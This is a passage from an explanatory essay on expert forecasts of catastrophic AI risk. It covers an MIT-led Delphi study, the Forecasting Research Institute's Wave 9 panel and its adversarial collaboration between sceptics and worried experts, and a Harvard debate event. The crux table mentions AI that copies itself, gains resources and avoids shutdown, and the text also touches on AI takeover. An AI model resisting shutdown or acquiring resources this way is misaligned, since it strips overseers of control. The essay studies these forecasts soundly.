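"Catastrophic" covered outcomes that varied in severity, including more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, and social harms such as a global loss of privacy. If a government values each life at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The organisers first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more than that much damage a year.

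The figures are also means rather than medians, so a few very high answers may have raised them. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI, particularly about the risks they specialise in.

### Eighteen risks of 10%

It is tempting to add these results up, but the total depends almost entirely on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

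1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If the risks overlap completely, so that either all 18 happen or none does, the chance is only 10%.

The risks in the study overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers is more a cause of other disasters than a separate disaster. If the 18 risks came from four independent sources, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 34%.

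The top risk alone averaged 21.5%, so if the panel's averages are right, the chance of at least one catastrophe should be at least about that high. The study does not support a more precise estimate because the organisers did not ask for the overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer one. Asking for it before showing the list would have helped, since splitting a danger into 24 parts can itself inflate the total.

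### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has more than 300 experts, along with 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. Its members answer new questions about AI roughly every month and write down their reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following the same people over time may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The written reasons should also help.

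In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The figures for a catastrophe by 2050 were 1% and 5%.

| | MIT-led Delphi study | Wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | More than 10% of people die within five years |
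| Assumption | No new precautions | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Summary figure | Average | Median |
| Result by 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | 0.08% to 1% |

The two studies used different definitions, so an expert could give 20% in one and 0.1% in the other without contradicting themselves. The death threshold in Wave 9 was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. That is roughly 800 times the threshold in the other study, and no amount of financial damage could meet it.

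Wave 9 also shows how much one panel's estimates depend on the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. If such an event does happen, experts saw a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, although a product of medians is only a rough guide to what the typical expert would say.

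That 16% is close to the Delphi figures. But an event that kills a million people also kills 50, so the Wave 9 event should be more likely than a catastrophe in the Delphi study, unless the catastrophe involves only social harm or losses that build up gradually. Yet the Delphi panel gave its top risk alone 21.5%. Catastrophes of those kinds could explain the difference, as could a more worried panel or the use of averages. The thresholds explain most of the gap between the headline results, but perhaps not all of it.

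Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance by 2050, more than the experts did, so they are not generally reluctant to predict serious harm from AI. Forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from faults in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which sounds strange. Superforecasters might therefore give low estimates of extinction because absurdity bias affects only their judgment of stranger outcomes, or because killing everyone is much harder than killing 50 people. Some Wave 9 forecasters gave a reason like the second, saying that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

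### When the question is biased

The later steps cannot repair a biased question, because every expert answers the same one. If the wording makes sceptics think of a film, their private estimates will reflect the film, everyone will see those estimates in the feedback, and the average will include them. Close agreement may make the result look more reliable.

The phrase "pursuing its own goals" may have had this effect in the Delphi study. The full definition included faults that people introduce when they design a system, but one participant, who seems to have had in mind a machine that becomes conscious, objected that AI is not yet advanced enough to "create their own goals". A title such as "AI acting against its designers' intentions" would have fitted the definition better, and giving it to a random half of the panel would have shown whether the original title changed the ratings.

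The five-level scale may have pushed estimates the other way, because people tend to spread probability evenly across the options they are given, which here would mean 20% each. If the experts gave an even split a quarter of the weight in their answers, even a panel that thought a catastrophe impossible would report 5%. This may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%, whatever its subject. The organisers could check by splitting "negligible" into two levels for half of the experts, which shouldn't change the reported probability of a catastrophe unless the scale is influencing the answers.

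## Adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical experts

Averaging the estimates of an expert who says 0.1% and one who says 25% doesn't show why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, the two experts try to find out together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this as an alternative to the usual academic quarrel, in which each side publishes its own experiments and criticises the other's. For example, he and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about whether asking for numbers of cases eliminates the conjunction fallacy, so they tested it together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

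In an adversarial collaboration, unlike an ordinary debate, the opponents must agree on definitions, describe each other's views fairly, and name in advance the evidence that would change their minds. A question whose answer would change either side's mind is called a crux. Naming cruxes early makes it harder for the losing side to say afterwards that the result never mattered.

The rules can also lead opponents to test the wrong thing. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments where every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of side issues. Experts on AI risk could likewise agree to forecast economic growth and then find that neither side's risk estimate depends on it.

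Even successful adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side conceding. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. About a third said that they or their opponents had changed their views, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the sample leaves out people who quarrelled and gave up.

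### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study in full, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament: nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 worried participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. Many were found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

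Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count.

For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls with opponents, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics were also given extra reading on the case for AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on it. The study was therefore a more thorough test of whether sceptics would change their views after hearing the worried side's case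 than of the reverse.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Worried, before | Worried, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of this change. Three of the six said that governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, and one gave no reason. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell although its median rose.

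### The questions tested as cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the risk from AI if it happened. The organisers used these estimates to calculate how much of the disagreement each question should remove once people know the answer. A negative figure means the two sides should end up further apart.

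| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance, worried | Chance, sceptics | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
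| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | −2.0% |
| World economic growth exceeds 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | −5.3% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

The best crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three of the abilities in the first row. For example, two participants with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9% respectively. Yael would raise her estimate to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities and lower it to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake, a sceptic, would hardly change his or her estimate either way.

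The organisers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. The expected gap is then about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than before. (The 5.4% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, so it differs slightly from this sum.)

Yael herself should not expect to move closer to Blake. She gave the discovery a 31.5% chance, and weighting her possible future estimates by that chance gives an average of 22.9%, the same as her starting estimate, as consistency requires. The expected convergence comes from giving weight to Blake's view that the discovery is less likely. So even the best crux reduces disagreement mostly by reassuring worried people if the discovery isn't made.

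The worst question in the table shows how little the groups trusted each other's experts. If the named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether experts like themselves would change their minds.

### Why the estimates barely moved

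Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding was not the main reason the two groups disagreed. In a final survey, each group gave the best arguments for both sides, and its summaries of the other side mostly matched what that side had written. But the organisers judged the match themselves. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the study noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one of the worried group's main arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. In a stricter test, worried experts would try to pick out the summaries that sceptics had written. If they couldn't, that would show that the sceptics understood the worried group's argument.

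Short-term forecasts also explained little of the gap, since most of it would remain whatever happened by 2030. The organisers concluded that the groups had different long-term expectations and trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems. If evaluators found the three abilities in the table, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics tended to see the world as more resilient, and that the groups disagreed about whether people could coordinate to regulate AI.

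Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would soon wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Worried participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves. Sceptics started from the low base rate of sudden change, and worried participants from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Some worried participants also thought base rates were of little use for a technology this new.

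A worried participant called Teshi pointed out that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried experts list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent steps with a 50% chance each, the sceptic's list gives a 6% chance of extinction and the worried expert's gives a 6% chance of survival. To decide which list is right, it would help to ask whether a single failure, such as a badly aligned system, is enough for catastrophe or whether several safeguards must fail together. Arguing about the burden of proof won't settle this.

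Readers of the forum post also argued about the burden of proof. One suggested that worried experts rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, whereas sceptics can simply point to it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. That is a fair reason for caution, but those records come mostly from questions about the next year or two.

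### Signs of the two biases

The sceptics' reasons count against the simplest form of absurdity bias, in which an expert dismisses AI risk without thinking about it. The sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject, could say what would worry them more, and often described their own estimates as too high for comfort. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They also did not reject every striking forecast about AI. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the worried group's figure.

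But some of their objections resembled film tropes. A sceptic called Flint asked why anyone should "assume relentlessly hostile intent", which the risk argument doesn't assume. Another, called Gus, described extinction as a risk from sentient machines, but added that "sentience" could just mean independent agency. On that reading, he was objecting that today's methods won't produce systems that act for themselves, and the risk argument does depend on such systems. The comments don't show whether a film influenced either man's estimate.

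The worried side showed warning signs as well. The organisers asked how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if AI killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried participants' median answer was 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any such incidents. Perhaps the deaths were easy to imagine at first, and people later thought of how governments would respond. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median may also have changed by chance.

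### The thousand-year estimates

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being, caused either by AI itself or by people misusing it.

| Period | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
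| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, which suggests they disagreed mainly about timing. Their median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were also far apart, at 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, although three sceptics answered "never".

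The sceptics' estimate was 0.12% for the period to 2100 and 30% for the next thousand years, but the second question also covered many more outcomes, including disasters that people could survive. Counting those outcomes multiplied the estimate for 2100 by about 63, from 0.12% to 7.6%. Extending the period to a thousand years multiplied it by only about four, from 7.6% to 30%. The wider range of outcomes therefore accounts for most of the proportional increase.

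The sceptics therefore did not find severe harm from AI absurd. It is harder to tell whether they found extinction absurd, because the thousand-year total includes less exotic disasters. One of these was a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI before 2100, to which the median sceptic gave a 4% chance and the median worried participant 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median sceptic gave 0.02% and the median worried participant 12%.

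The sceptics' figures don't look inflated by the longer period, although a distant date could also make a strange claim easier to accept. Almost anything seems possible by 3023, and forecasters won't live to be ridiculed for a mistake. But a constant yearly risk that added up to 7.6% by 2100 would reach about 64% over the thousand years, more than twice what the sceptics said. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at most economically important mental work by 2100, but the sceptics also expected a delay because they thought that robots would lag behind, some tasks would still need people, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

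Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the event the same and asking sceptics to suppose that AI displaces humans by 2050. If the sceptics dispute only the timing, their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 should rise close to the worried group's. If it stays near 0.1%, they either have another objection or still find early extinction absurd. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who assumed rapid progress still gave a much lower risk than AI experts did, so the two groups probably disagree about more than timing.

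### An hour at Harvard

An audience at Harvard University changed its views more in an hour in March 2026 than the two groups did in eight weeks of argument. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares the answers of 89 people before and after the event.

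The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies met little outside interference, rose from 50% to 70%. This rise overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
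|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People more familiar with the topic shifted less, which is what we would expect if newcomers were learning arguments that others already knew. But newcomers may also be easier to sway because they have fewer counterarguments ready. The groups started with similar estimates, so people who already knew the arguments were not noticeably more worried than people who didn't. That is surprising if the arguments have a lasting effect, though a talk with such a title may attract only newcomers who are already worried. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people.

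### Persuasion and correction

The audience's shift doesn't show that anyone's estimate became more accurate. A good speaker for the other side might have lowered the same people's estimates. Kestin and Soares could test this by randomly assigning people to hear a worried speaker or a sceptical one. If each group moved towards its speaker's view, the shifts would mostly reflect persuasion.

Researchers can call a change of mind a correction when they know the right answer. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* discusses experiments in which people believed conspiracy theories less after an AI presented counter-evidence. The theories were unfounded, so the change was an improvement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as changes in belief. They compared debates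 with advice from a single AI that argued for the right answer half the time. Anyone who always followed that advice would often change their mind but be right only half the time.

People may also be influenced by who they think is speaking. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they had debated a person. This is only a correlation, and being persuaded may have affected whether they thought their opponent was an AI.

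An expert who doesn't change their estimate isn't necessarily biased either. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they started with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, people seldom start with the same beliefs. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% both learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The sceptic should go up to about 0.2% and the worried expert to 40%. Both would be responding correctly, even though the gap between them would grow from about 25 to about 40 percentage points.

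The 22 participants also had little new evidence to respond to, since they mostly heard arguments about the future. If not changing their minds were a sign of bias, it would count against both groups.

### Small groups and no known answer

With only 11 people on each side, one unusual participant can noticeably change a result. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably say which of the many cruxes were better, and that people within each group often disagreed about them. They say the small size allowed much deeper discussion. The lack of convergence is clearer than the ranking of cruxes, because even at the end the sceptics' highest estimate was below the worried group's lowest.

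However, the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and people with settled views may be the least likely to change their minds. Experts nearer the middle might have learned more from each other. Picking strong opponents makes sense for finding out what divides the two sides, but the results can't show how a typical AI researcher would respond. The organisers also looked for good communicators, so a less friendly group might have done worse.

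The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the true risk. Kahneman and Hertwig could run an experiment, but Blake and Yael can't measure how often AI leads to catastrophe. The organisers instead looked for cruxes that people could check by 2030. The answers will show which group understood the near future better, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no link to views about long-run risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both sides might be wrong, but that writing the numbers down lets people see where each side starts.

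### Using AI to help opponents collaborate

Language models can take over some of the work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe a dispute about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. The models sorted the two camps' claims, which helped identify the main disagreements, and drafted possible experiments. The researchers improved the designs, committed to the plans, and then ran two experiments.

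People overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when that group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this collaboration with one without AI, so the new data may explain most of the convergence.

In a dispute about AI risk, a language model could collect hundreds of possible cruxes, spot when two people are using "takeover" differently, and check whether their conditional forecasts are consistent. It can't supply the missing data about the long-run future. It may also be a poor referee, because its developer has an interest in how dangerous people think AI is, and its training data includes both sides' writing and fiction. The two sides could reduce this problem by using models from several developers and by each approving the summary of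 its own view before the other replies.
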